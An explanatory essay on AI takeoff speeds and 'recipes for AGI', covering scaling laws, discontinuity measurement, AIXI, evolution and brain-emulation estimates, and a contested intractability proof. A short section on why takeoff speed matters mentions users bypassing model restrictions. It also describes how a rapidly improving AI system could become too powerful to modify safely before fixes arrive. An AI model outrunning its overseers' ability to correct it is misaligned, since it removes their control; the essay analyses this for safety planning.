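# Whether AI capability could jump suddenly: physical limits and the "recipe for AGI"

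## What a sudden jump in AI capability would be

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about how abruptly it might arrive. Some think one group could find the right method, run it on existing computers, and go within weeks from unremarkable systems to ones that outperform every human expert. They often add that the method may be simple enough to fit on a page. Others expect AI to keep improving as most technologies have, through many small advances that each require chips, electricity, data, experiments and time. Much of the disagreement comes from people using "jump" and "possible" to mean different things.

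### AGI and superintelligence

Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in 1997 for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recount this history in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* and say that the field still has no clear way to measure how far off AGI is.

There is no agreed threshold for AGI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets it at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets it at the level of a well-educated adult and deliberately leaves out physical abilities such as motor skill. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) collects other definitions used by forecasters. Some require systems that can automate nearly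 all AI research, while others require an economic change as large as the Industrial Revolution.

The threshold chosen for AGI affects how sudden its arrival looks. Hendrycks and colleagues score AI systems on ten abilities, each worth up to 10%. In 2025 they gave GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, a total of 57%, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing but zero for storing long-term memories. If a later system had full marks on the other nine abilities but still couldn't store long-term memories, adding that ability would take it from 90% to AGI in one step, although most of the work would have been done years earlier.

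Superintelligence is a much higher standard. It means an AI system far more capable than people, or large organisations of people, in nearly all domains, so a program that only beats everyone at the board game Go does not qualify. Genewein and colleagues have in mind a system that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and would need perhaps a tenth of the time.

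### Compute and scaling laws

Developers make most current AI systems by training a neural network. They feed it huge amounts of text or other data and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts that data better. This takes a great deal of arithmetic. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, FLOP/s measures operations per second, and training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, estimate training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24, FLOP. People compare numbers this large in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten.

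A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's prediction error falls as compute, data or model size grows. The simplest version for compute is

error = a × C^(−b)

where C is training compute and researchers estimate the constants a and b from a series of smaller training runs. Take b = 0.05. Ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), which is about 0.89, so the error falls by about 11%. The next tenfold increase takes 11% off what is left. To halve the error a developer would need 2^(1/b) times the compute, which here is 2^20, or roughly a million times as much.

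No model can predict text perfectly, because people do not write predictably. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, therefore adds a constant floor to the formula, so that only the error above the floor, the reducible part, shrinks with compute. Exponents near 0.05 come from older fits without a floor. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) compares the 0.057 from one such fit with values of 0.155 to 0.178 from a later study that included a floor. With those larger exponents, ten times the compute removes about a third of the reducible error, and halving that error takes between fifty and ninety times the compute. The 11% figure therefore understates the drop in reducible error, but the gains are still steady and still take ever more compute.

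Such curves are some evidence against jumps. But Zhao and Ren stress that an exponent describes one family of models over the measured range, and that a new training method can change both the slope and the floor. Someone who expects a sudden jump can accept the curve and still expect a researcher to find a different one. Prediction error is also only a stand-in for what the system can do, which is what people care about.

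Algorithmic progress lets AI developers reach the same performance with less compute, which has the same effect as owning more chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5, spending by 2.5 and algorithmic efficiency by 3. The product is a little over 11, which they round down to one order of magnitude a year in "effective compute". They warn that every factor is uncertain.

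### How to measure a discontinuity

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop, defines a leap more strictly than most people do. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* defines a discontinuity as progress in one step that would have taken many years at the earlier rate. The size of the discontinuity is that number of years minus the time that actually passed.

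Suppose the best score on some test has been rising by 5 points a year and stands at 100. A year later, a new system scores 180. At the previous rate, the 80-point gain would have taken 16 years. It took one, so the discontinuity is 15 years.

The difficulty is deciding what the earlier rate of progress was. Suppose the scores in four successive years are 10, 20, 40 and 320. Someone who assumes yearly doubling will count the last rise as three years of progress in one, a discontinuity of two years. Someone who assumes an average gain of 15 points a year will find a discontinuity of nearly eighteen years. AI Impacts leaves this choice to the researcher's judgement, leans towards exponential growth in doubtful cases, and uses the word "robust" only for clear departures from an established trend. It reports discontinuities of more than ten years and calls those of more than a hundred "large".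 It does not count a burst that only catches up with the trend after a long stall, or the first appearance of a new kind of thing. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of the first scooter of a new brand, which is infinitely many years of progress in the number of such scooters but is not very informative.

A real discontinuity could come from an overhang, a stock of unused resources, such as chips or knowledge, that a new method could exploit at once. *Takeoff*, part of an online textbook on AI safety, describes two kinds. In a hardware overhang, there are already enough computers to run many powerful AI systems and only the software is missing. In a data overhang, the missing piece is an algorithm that can make good use of existing data. If someone found a method that needed a hundredth of the compute, every existing chip would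 do the work of a hundred. At a normal rate of tenfold a year, that would be two years of progress at once, without any new factories. It would still fall far short of AI Impacts' measure of ten years' progress, which at that rate means a ten-billion-fold increase in effective compute. That measure is demanding in a field that already moves fast, and a step too small to meet it could still matter a good deal.

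### Four claims that people run together

"Hard takeoff" is the traditional phrase for an abrupt rise of AI, but it is ambiguous. In *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, Garfinkel (2020) separated two hypotheses that the phrase had long covered.

Sudden emergence is the hypothesis that AI capability will jump to AGI, with AI systems remaining mostly inconsequential until one day an extremely capable one appears (Issawiki, *Sudden emergence*). Explosive aftermath is the hypothesis that the jump will start from AGI, with AI improving extremely rapidly to superintelligence once the first highly capable system exists (Issawiki, *Explosive aftermath*). The usual mechanism given for explosive aftermath is the mathematician I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines.

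Either could happen without the other. A laboratory might suddenly reach AGI and then find the next improvement as hard as ever, or AGI might arrive gradually and the explosion begin afterwards. In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel describes a gradual version in which there is a first AGI but no single moment when the world changes. One year a machine beats the best human at chess, another year a machine matches a typical person at recognising certain images, and meanwhile individual systems become broader and more independent. Eventually one system can do everything a person can, but by then it already outperforms people at most tasks, and many other very competent systems exist.

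A third claim is that progress will be fast but continuous. If the first year's worth of progress takes twelve months, and each further year's worth takes 20% less time than the one before, then the first ten years' worth takes about four and a half years and the next ten takes less than six months, without a leap at any point. AI Impacts similarly argues that feedback loops in which AI improves AI produce no discontinuity, strictly speaking, because each step is only a little faster than the last, but that people living through one may find it hard to tell from a discontinuity.

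Finally, progress may look sudden only from outside. If a company improves its systems every month but releases one every two years, the public will see large jumps where its engineers see gradual progress. Sparse measurement has the same effect. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, notes that with five data points spread over many orders of magnitude of compute, a smooth trend can appear to break. *Takeoff* even describes continuity as a measure of surprise. That description is useful for planning a response, but it makes whether progress counts as sudden depend on who is observing it.

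Whether a change counts as a sudden jump also depends on what progress is measured against. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* assumes that general AI capabilities will show no large jumps relative to compute, research effort and data, but makes no such assumption about calendar time. If AI systems took over AI research, the amount of research effort could increase sharply. Capabilities might then jump relative to calendar time while staying on trend relative to research effort. AI Impacts measures jumps in years of earlier progress, which is a measure of calendar time.

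### Three senses of "possible"

The word "possible" is as ambiguous as "jump". No law of physics forbids carrying passengers from London to Sydney in an hour, but no airline has a craft that could do it. If a company built one, whether it would be selling tickets ten years from now would depend on money and demand.

The claim that AI could jump suddenly can mean three things. The weakest is that physical law allows a jump. Physics does limit computation, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes those limits as too distant to affect when AGI arrives. The second is that somebody could bring about a jump with the chips, power stations and know-how that now exist. Whether this is true can change over time, because engineering that is out of reach this year may be routine in ten years. The third, which is what most people want to know about, is that a jump is likely. AI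 Impacts starts from how rarely any technology jumps (it has found ten clear cases of more than a century's progress at once) and is unconvinced by the arguments that AGI will be an exception, though it considers the question open.

Arguments go wrong when they switch from one sense to another. Physics might permit an overnight leap that no one could carry out with the chips now in data centres. Even if those chips could not support a leap, the chips of 2040 might.

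### Why the answer matters

Whether AI improves gradually or in a sudden jump determines how much warning people get and whether they can make their mistakes on weaker systems first. According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company once expected AGI to arrive at a single discontinuous moment, so it treated its existing systems with more caution than their power warranted. For example, it at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. OpenAI now expects continuous progress, with the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On that view, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, so releasing the current one is part of the safety work. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned of catastrophe from AI, asks what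 "continuous" means here. The question is fair because continuous progress can still be very quick.

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* observes that gradual progress gives people time to test AIs slightly below the human level and to win governments' support, whereas a sudden jump gives little warning. Garfinkel expects that if advanced systems have some deep flaw, milder versions of it will show up in less important systems and cause smaller failures. But Garfinkel concedes that warning doesn't guarantee action, and gives climate change as an example.

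Google DeepMind's approach to safety depends heavily on the assumption that AI capability will not make large jumps relative to inputs. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* therefore plans for the capabilities now in view and does not try to devise safeguards that would hold for an arbitrarily powerful system. The plan can tolerate surprises if they are fairly small, rare and confined to narrow skills. A jump from incapable to reliable across the board would break it, because there would be no intermediate system on which to discover that a safeguard fails.

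In the harder case, progress is fast but continuous, and the intermediate systems would exist for perhaps only a few weeks each. At present, when users find prompts that bypass a language model's restrictions, the developer can fix the fault in the next version. *Takeoff* warns that if capability rose fast enough, the system could become too powerful to modify safely before the fix was ready. DeepMind's answer is that AI will also have to do most of the safety research, so that safety research speeds up along with AI capability. That would help only if people had established good grounds for trusting the AI systems doing this research before the acceleration began.

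## Recipes for AGI and what each leaves out

The Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival, publishes an excerpt from an essay on the road to AGI. The writer knows of no theory that rules out AGI, but doubts that large language models such as the GPT series will lead to it. The writer argues that "physics itself will prevent any sudden and unexpected leap" from present systems to AGI or beyond, even though it is easy to talk about a "recipe for AGI" in the abstract. The excerpt does not derive this conclusion from any physical law.

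The claim about recipes is easier to check than the claim about physics because people have written down several recipes. Some come far closer to a working machine than others.

### From existence proof to affordable procedure

At minimum, a recipe for AGI offers an existence proof, which shows that general intelligence is possible. Human brains are one example. A specification goes further and states exactly what the machine must do, but may not give any way to do it. A runnable procedure lists steps that an ordinary computer would finish with enough time and memory. An affordable procedure would also finish on chips that someone can buy, within a reasonable budget and time.

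A program can be short and still take far too long to run. For example, a short program could play perfect chess by working through every possible position and always choosing the move that leads to the best result if both sides play perfectly from then on. But chess has more than 10^44 legal positions, and a computer that examined 10^21 of them a second would need over 10^15 years. Real chess programs look at a tiny fraction of the positions and estimate the rest. Genewein and colleagues make the same point about AI in general. They argue that giving brute-force search more compute fails nearly everywhere outside toy problems, and that the large gains have come from ways of searching less.

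### AIXI

Marcus Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) set out the most famous short recipe, a formula for an ideal agent that he named AIXI. Hutter started from the idea that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but would not produce a good driver, because nobody has defined good driving as exactly as the rules define chess. AIXI was his attempt to define general intelligence with that exactness.

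Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the agent's choice of action on one line:

aₖ = argmax_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ_{q} 2^(−ℓ(q))

where the last sum runs over every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ.

In each cycle k, the agent performs an action aₖ, and the environment then returns an observation oₖ, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward rₖ. In chess, the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. The last cycle is m.

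The formula is easiest to read from right to left. U is a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program. Each program q is a possible explanation of the world that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. Its length in bits is ℓ(q), so the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)) halves with every extra bit, and short explanations count for more than long ones. AIXI learns only by permanently dropping programs from the sum when their output contradicts what has already happened.

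The square bracket contains the total reward from the present cycle to the last. The alternating sums and maxima in front of it represent the agent's planning. Each sum averages over what the environment might return, and each maximum assumes that the agent will then choose its best action. The argmax selects the first action of the best plan.

Suppose that two programs fit everything AIXI has seen, one 20 bits long and the other 23, and that only one action remains. The shorter program gets eight times the weight, so the probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9. If the shorter program is right, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives 0. If the longer one is right, the left button gives 0 and the right button gives 10. The expected reward is 8/9 for pressing left and 10/9 for pressing right, so AIXI presses right. If more actions remained, pressing right would also test the programs,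 since a reward of 0 would rule out the longer one.

Genewein and colleagues, a group that includes Hutter, describe AIXI as ideal in the sense that no other agent earns more reward on average over all computable environments, with simpler environments given more weight. In any single environment, another agent may do better.

AIXI is a complete specification, but nobody can run it. One reason, as explained in *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), is that the agent would have to look through infinitely many possible environments. Another is that some programs run forever without producing the next output, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which ones. A computer working on the formula could keep improving its guess at the best action and would eventually get it right, but it could never confirm that it had. Hutter calls this "limit-computable".

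### AIXItl, the version that halts

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) addresses the difficulty with a bounded agent called AIXItl, which considers only programs that are at most l bits long and run for at most t steps per cycle. Each program must output both an action and an estimate of the reward that will follow.

Before it acts, AIXItl generates every string of bits up to a fixed length and checks whether it is a valid mathematical proof that some program never overestimates its reward. It keeps only the programs with such proofs. In each cycle, it runs each of these programs for t steps and takes the action with the highest estimate. About 2^l programs fit within l bits, so one cycle takes time of order t × 2^l.

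Thirty-eight characters of plain text are about 300 bits, which have 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, possible values. That is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, usually estimated at around 10^80. A program that could hold a conversation would be much longer than 38 characters. Searching for proofs before the first action takes even longer, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program.

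Hutter concedes all this, calling the factor 2^l "unreasonably large". Even so, he proves that AIXItl does at least as well, by his measure, as every program within the limits that has a short enough proof, so if any such program outperforms people, AIXItl will too. The code for AIXItl is also tiny, because its length grows only with the logarithm of the limits. The length of a recipe is therefore almost no guide to how much computation it takes to carry out. Sequoia Capital's *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion* argues that extreme AI scenarios concentrate on what is logically possible and neglect what is physically possible, and AIXItl is an especially clear example.

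Besides computing time, both versions need experience and a source of rewards. Hutter notes that a robot controlled by AIXI would start with essentially no knowledge of the world. It might work perfectly until its battery was nearly empty and then stop forever, before it could learn about recharging.

Researchers have built rough approximations of AIXI. Hutter reports that one from 2011 learned noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and Pac-Man by trial and error, without being given the rules. He thought it would be sensational if one algorithm could learn hundreds of arcade games this way. By 2015 DeepMind had trained one learning method separately on 49 Atari games and reached roughly human scores on more than half of them, but the method used a neural network and owed little to AIXI. Genewein and colleagues accept that this theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. They compare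 it to thermodynamics, which does not immediately show how to build a modern engine.

### Re-running evolution

Evolution produced general intelligence at least once, through a process that required no understanding of how intelligence works. So one recipe is to simulate a population of creatures and let the successful ones reproduce with small variations over many generations. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation that might take. Cotra wanted to forecast when AI would transform the economy and, according to Epoch AI's summary, treated compute as a key bottleneck.

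According to CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 of our ancestors were alive at any one time, counting other animals with nervous systems, and that each performed on average as much computation as a nematode, a tiny worm, for a total of about 10^41 FLOP. If these ancestors lived over a period of about a billion years, or 3 × 10^16 seconds, each animal averaged roughly 3,000 operations a second.

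A million AI chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would together deliver 10^21 FLOP/s. At that rate, a run of 10^41 FLOP would take 10^20 seconds, or about 3 trillion years, which is more than two hundred times the present age of the universe. Even if computing power per dollar keeps growing at Genewein and colleagues' rate of 1.5-fold a year, it will be almost seventy years before the same money buys a machine that could finish the run in three years.

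The estimate is probably higher than what AGI requires, because evolution was not directed at intelligence, while engineers can aim at a goal and keep what they learn. But it is too low for the simulation itself, because it counts only the computation inside nervous systems. The simulated animals would also need bodies, food, weather, predators and one another, in enough detail for intelligence to be an advantage, and nobody knows how much detail that is. Intelligence may also have evolved on Earth by luck, and the recipe doesn't specify which simulated worlds would produce minds like ours and which would produce only simple animals such as worms.

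Evolution shows that general intelligence can be produced, but it is an incomplete recipe for AGI, and even the part whose cost people can estimate would far exceed any present budget.

### Whole brain emulation

Another recipe is to copy the human brain, which shows that general intelligence is possible. In whole brain emulation, researchers would scan a brain in fine detail, translate the scan into a model of its cells and connections, and simulate the model on a computer. If the copy were accurate enough, it would think as the original did, and researchers could make it without a theory of intelligence.

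Scanning has the clearest record of any stage. In 2024 a team from Harvard and Google published a map of about one cubic millimetre of human cortex. The sample contained about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other, and the data took up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 × 10^15 bytes). A whole brain has more than a million times that volume, so scanning it at the same resolution would produce over 10^21 bytes.

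Translation is harder to schedule because it depends partly on knowledge that biologists don't yet have. In 1986 they published the wiring of a nematode with only 302 neurons, but decades later they still could not derive the worm's behaviour from the wiring alone. Pictures show where two neurons meet, but they give only indirect evidence of how strongly one drives the other, and they leave out much of the chemistry that changes how a neuron responds.

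The computing power needed for a simulation depends on how much of that chemistry matters. In a 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that a real-time simulation would take about 10^18 FLOP/s if a fairly simple model of each neuron is enough, 10^22 if the electrical behaviour inside each cell matters, and 10^25 if its metabolism does too. The same million-chip machine could run a thousand real-time emulations in the first case, but only one in the last, ten thousand times slower than real time.

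Of all the recipes, brain emulation could most easily produce a jump at the last step, since half an emulated brain may be of little use. But a complete human emulation would probably follow working emulations of smaller animals, which people would see coming.

### Modular designs

One recipe for AGI is to list the abilities a mind needs and build a part for each. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, published a well-known design of this kind, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. LeCun does not expect AGI to arrive as a single event, and the paper is more a research programme than building instructions.

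The design has six modules. A perception module estimates the present state of the world from the senses. A world model predicts what will happen next, including the result of each possible action. A cost module computes a single number for how undesirable a state is. This number combines fixed drives, comparable to pain or hunger, with a trained estimate of future costs. An actor proposes actions, a short-term memory stores recent and predicted states, and a configurator adjusts the other five modules to the task.

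To plan, the actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the outcome, the cost module scores it, and the actor revises the sequence until the score stops improving. This is the same loop of prediction and choice as AIXI's, but it needs far less computation because it uses one learned world model instead of every possible program. LeCun also proposed reducing the computation needed for learning by having the world model predict an abstract summary of the next scene, without details such as the position of every leaf on a tree.

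LeCun left open how the configurator would learn to split a complicated task into smaller ones, which is a large part of what people mean by intelligence. The design also needs the right fixed drives and a world model that stays accurate over hours or weeks as well as seconds. In 2025 Meta released V-JEPA 2, a world model along these lines. It learned from more than a million hours of video and then from 62 hours of robot footage, after which a robot arm could use it to plan how to pick up and move unfamiliar objects. Parts of the recipe are therefore already runnable and affordable. But the recipe is still incomplete, because it names the parts and how they connect without explaining how to make all of them work.

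### Predicting text at scale

The recipe for today's leading systems is also short. Developers train a very large neural network to predict the next word of a vast amount of text, then reward it for completing tasks well. This second stage is called reinforcement learning, and it strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward.

*The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay written soon after OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, is one of the boldest early statements of the case. It argues that intelligence is just simple neural units and learning rules applied to varied experience at a scale then out of reach. GPT-3 was 117 times the size of GPT-2 but otherwise much like it, with an architecture the essay describes as obsolete. Yet GPT-3 could pick up a new task, such as unscrambling anagrams, from a few examples in a user's prompt, an ability OpenAI had not designed into it.

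The essay also suggests how a network could gain an ability by learning to predict text. At first, the easiest way for the network to reduce its error on sums is to memorise them. But text from the internet contains far more sums than a network can store. With enough data, a part of the network that does addition will predict better than one that stores answers, and will take up less space, so training favours it. The same pressure applies to grammar, facts and, if the believers are right, reasoning.

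Some theory also supports this. Genewein and colleagues describe training on internet-scale text as a limited approximation of the predictor inside AIXI, because a network that predicts varied data well has to find short explanations for it. Adding a planner would complete the resemblance to AIXI. They do not regard the argument as conclusive, and they note that current models are still weak at continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning.

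This recipe takes far less compute than the others. Training GPT-3 cost roughly $5 million and took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is less than 1/10^17 of Cotra's estimate for evolution.

### From one sentence to a working system

The best reply to the sceptic is that this recipe was also one sentence long, and it has taken AI very far. *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that fairly straightforward methods, at a feasible scale, could produce signs of abstract reasoning, which most people would not have predicted ten or fifteen years earlier. Later systems of this kind have done much more. Genewein and colleagues list a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, with draft fixes.

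But the sentence left out nearly all the work. Developers had to decide which text to include in the "vast amount of text", collect it, filter out the rubbish and remove duplicates. By 2024 the carefully prepared public collections had reached three trillion tokens. Developers also had to work out how large "very large" should be. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters but read only about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two for each parameter. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and about twenty tokens for each, outperformed much larger models, which showed that the leading laboratories had spent two years training models on far too little text for their size.

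The hardware also creates problems. At two bytes each, GPT-3's parameters fill 350 gigabytes, more than four times the memory of the best chips available when it appeared, and training needs several times more memory. Engineers therefore have to divide the model among many chips connected by very fast links. The chips must exchange results at every step, so one broken chip or bad cable can stop all of them.

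Meta had trouble training its own model of GPT-3's size, even though OpenAI had already published the method. Training took two months on about a thousand chips, and hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts. The training also diverged several times, meaning the prediction error rose sharply when it should have been falling. Each time, the engineers had to go back to an earlier saved copy and continue with smaller adjustments to the model. The finished model, OPT-175B, appeared in May 2022, two years after GPT-3, and performed about as well.

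By 2024 Meta was training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips. It counted 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, but only three needed much manual work because it had automated most of the recovery. The recipe leaves out this kind of skill, which builds up over time.

The reinforcement learning stage needed ingredients of its own, most importantly many tasks whose results a computer can check, such as math problems with known answers and programs that must pass tests. The method also kept changing. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the gain in algorithmic efficiency to the combined effect of many small changes, and less of it to breakthroughs such as the transformer, the network design behind modern language models.

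### Whether this history favours the sceptic or the believer

The sceptic is right on the narrow point that knowing a recipe has been much less useful than being able to carry it out. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017 for anyone to read, but no reader built AGI from it, and ChatGPT took another five years. When Meta followed a published recipe with a thousand chips and an expert team, it caught up with a two-year-old model but did not leap ahead of anyone.

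However, shortages of money and chips, faulty equipment, and mistakes in using the hardware slowed the recipe down, and physics played little part. These were all engineering problems, and engineers solved them quickly by historical standards. The delay is therefore weak evidence for the Lifeboat essay's claim that physical law forbids a leap.

The recipe was only a sentence long, but the believer is right that this was a poor guide to how far the method would go, and that point matters more in the long run. Much of what the sentence left out turned out to be work that a well-funded organisation could plan and pay for. In 2020, though, it was reasonable to think that such a short recipe must be missing some deep further idea, and that more scale would soon stop helping.

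There is a selection effect here, because people remember scaling as the short recipe that worked. AI researchers have proposed simple routes to general intelligence since the 1950s, and most of them led to systems that did one thing well or did little. This history shows that a short recipe can be enough, but it gives little reason to trust the next one before somebody has tried it.

People still disagree about how fast the next recipe could advance if it worked. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went on scaling up, which has now been done. If someone found a better method in 2030, a leading laboratory could almost immediately give it enough compute for a model the size of a human brain. People who expect an undiscovered brain-like method, such as the researcher Steven Byrnes, can reasonably say that the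 transformer's slow spread is little evidence of how fast such a method would advance.

The argument holds for chips, which were the slowest ingredient, but it is weaker for the others. A new method might need different data, such as years of a robot's experience instead of text, and its developers would have to discover what makes training diverge and which proportions don't work. Meta's engineers needed months of repairs even though they had a published method. Existing data centres would probably shorten the five years a great deal, but they would most help the few companies that own them. A leap by an unknown group with a page of instructions is therefore the least likely scenario.

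## Attempts to prove or calculate how hard the recipe is to carry out

Training on human data has worked well enough that the reply "a description is not a machine" settles little by itself. Some researchers have tried to turn that reply into a result that others can check. In 2024, a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists published a proof that no feasible method can learn human-like behaviour from data. In 2023, two forecasters multiplied the probabilities of ten requirements and put the chance of AGI transforming the economy by 2043 at 0.4%. Both results depend heavily on choices made before any mathematics.

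### A theorem about learning human behaviour

The proof comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, and therefore that a machine could in principle behave as people do. They ask whether an engineer could use learning from examples to find such a machine.

The imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, works under far better conditions than any real laboratory. Ingenia can draw error-free examples at will, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it, and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. A suitable program is also guaranteed to exist. The main restriction is a maximum program length, K, which represents the memory available.

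The standard for success is very low. Out of a fixed set B of possible behaviours, a smaller set Bₛ counts as human-like in situation s. A random choice would be human-like with probability |Bₛ|/|B|, and Ingenia's program A has to do only slightly better:

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here n is the length of a situation in bits. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. For example, if in every situation 5 out of 100 behaviours are human-like, situations are 1,000 bits long, and the margin is 1/n², then guessing scores 5% and the program must score 5.0001%. The learning method may fail most of the time, as long as its chance of success doesn't shrink too fast as situations get longer.

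Van Rooij and colleagues prove that this problem is intractable. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method can solve it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size. For a problem of size n = 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10^30.

The proof relies on the known difficulty of another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Each example is a string of n bits with a label of 0 or 1. Either an efficient program of length k or less predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length beats guessing by more than a tiny margin. For strings of 1,000 bits, that margin could be 1 in 10^151. The task is to decide which case holds. Hirahara proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022) that this is NP-hard despite the wide gap between the cases, meaning it is at least as hard as every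 problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems, though nobody has proved it.

Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose that some fast learning method solves Ingenia's problem.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat its strings as "situations" and its labels as "behaviours", and set K equal to k.
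3. Run the learning method on these examples many times, and test each program it produces on fresh examples.
4. If the best program clearly beats guessing, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".
5. All these steps are fast, so together they solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since that is impossible if the usual belief is right, the fast learning method cannot exist.

The authors describe any AI built in the next few decades as a "decoy" that may seem human in casual tests but will be wrong in exponentially many situations. They apply this to single abilities, such as language and reasoning, as well as to whole minds. They also argue that engineers could not build a mind piece by piece, because a fast way to make the pieces and join them would be a fast way to make the whole.

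### Guerzhoy's reply

The problem is in step 2. Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that Ingenia's examples are records of what people do, but the examples in step 2 can follow any pattern, provided that a computer can generate them quickly. A method might learn human behaviour very well and still fail on these other patterns. It would then not help with Perfect-vs-Chance, and there would be no contradiction.

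The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn every pattern a computer can produce. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that this is true under standard assumptions about cryptography. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) explains that it follows from the definition of a pseudorandom function, whose outputs no fast method can tell from random ones without the secret key. A fast method that learned to predict the outputs could tell them apart from random ones.

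Guerzhoy tests the proof by applying it to other tasks. Nothing in the mathematics is specific to people, so the same argument would show that no computer can feasibly learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection. Neural networks have done this successfully since 2012. The argument would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

Van Rooij and colleagues consider it important that the proof covers only examples a computer can generate quickly. Guerzhoy answers that this restriction excludes very little, since a computer can also quickly generate strings that no person would produce.

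The original paper suggests a better defence. People can respond to an unlimited range of new situations, and with pen and paper they can in principle carry out any computation, so some human behaviour might be as hard to learn as a cipher. Guerzhoy replies that people have small working memories and usually write down intermediate steps. Learning may become much easier if the training data include those steps, and without them the problem may become as artificial as predicting coded messages without the key. People may also mostly use well-known algorithms, whose code could be in the training data. None of this shows that all human behaviour is learnable, but repairing the proof would require showing that the unlearnable part exists and matters.

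Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved the opposite of the theorem. The reply has since appeared in the journal that published the original paper. Van Rooij and several co-authors have stood by their result in later work.

### Why worst-case hardness says little about a particular problem

A proof that a problem is NP-hard concerns the problem's hardest cases. In the satisfiability problem, the task is to decide whether the letters in a list of conditions, such as "A or B or not C", can each be set to true or false so that every condition is met. This is NP-hard in general, but a computer can quickly solve even a very long list if no condition mentions more than two letters. The difficulty of a particular list therefore depends on its structure.

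Human behaviour has a lot of structure. Chess players follow the rules of chess, speakers follow a grammar, and photographs mostly show solid objects with edges. A learning method can have built-in assumptions, called inductive biases, that suit such structure. For example, the convolutional networks that first did well on ImageNet apply the same small pattern detectors across the whole picture. A search without such assumptions might never have succeeded. Guerzhoy accepts that researchers may never find good enough biases for all human behaviour, but nobody has proved that they can't.

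*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) proves that if an AI system has to do well on average no matter how anyone weights the tasks, its guaranteed score is its score on its worst task, because someone could put all the weight on that task. A system that scores 99% on 999 tasks and zero on one would have a guaranteed score of zero, although its average with equal weights would be almost 99%. A claim about AGI therefore has to specify which tasks matter and how much.

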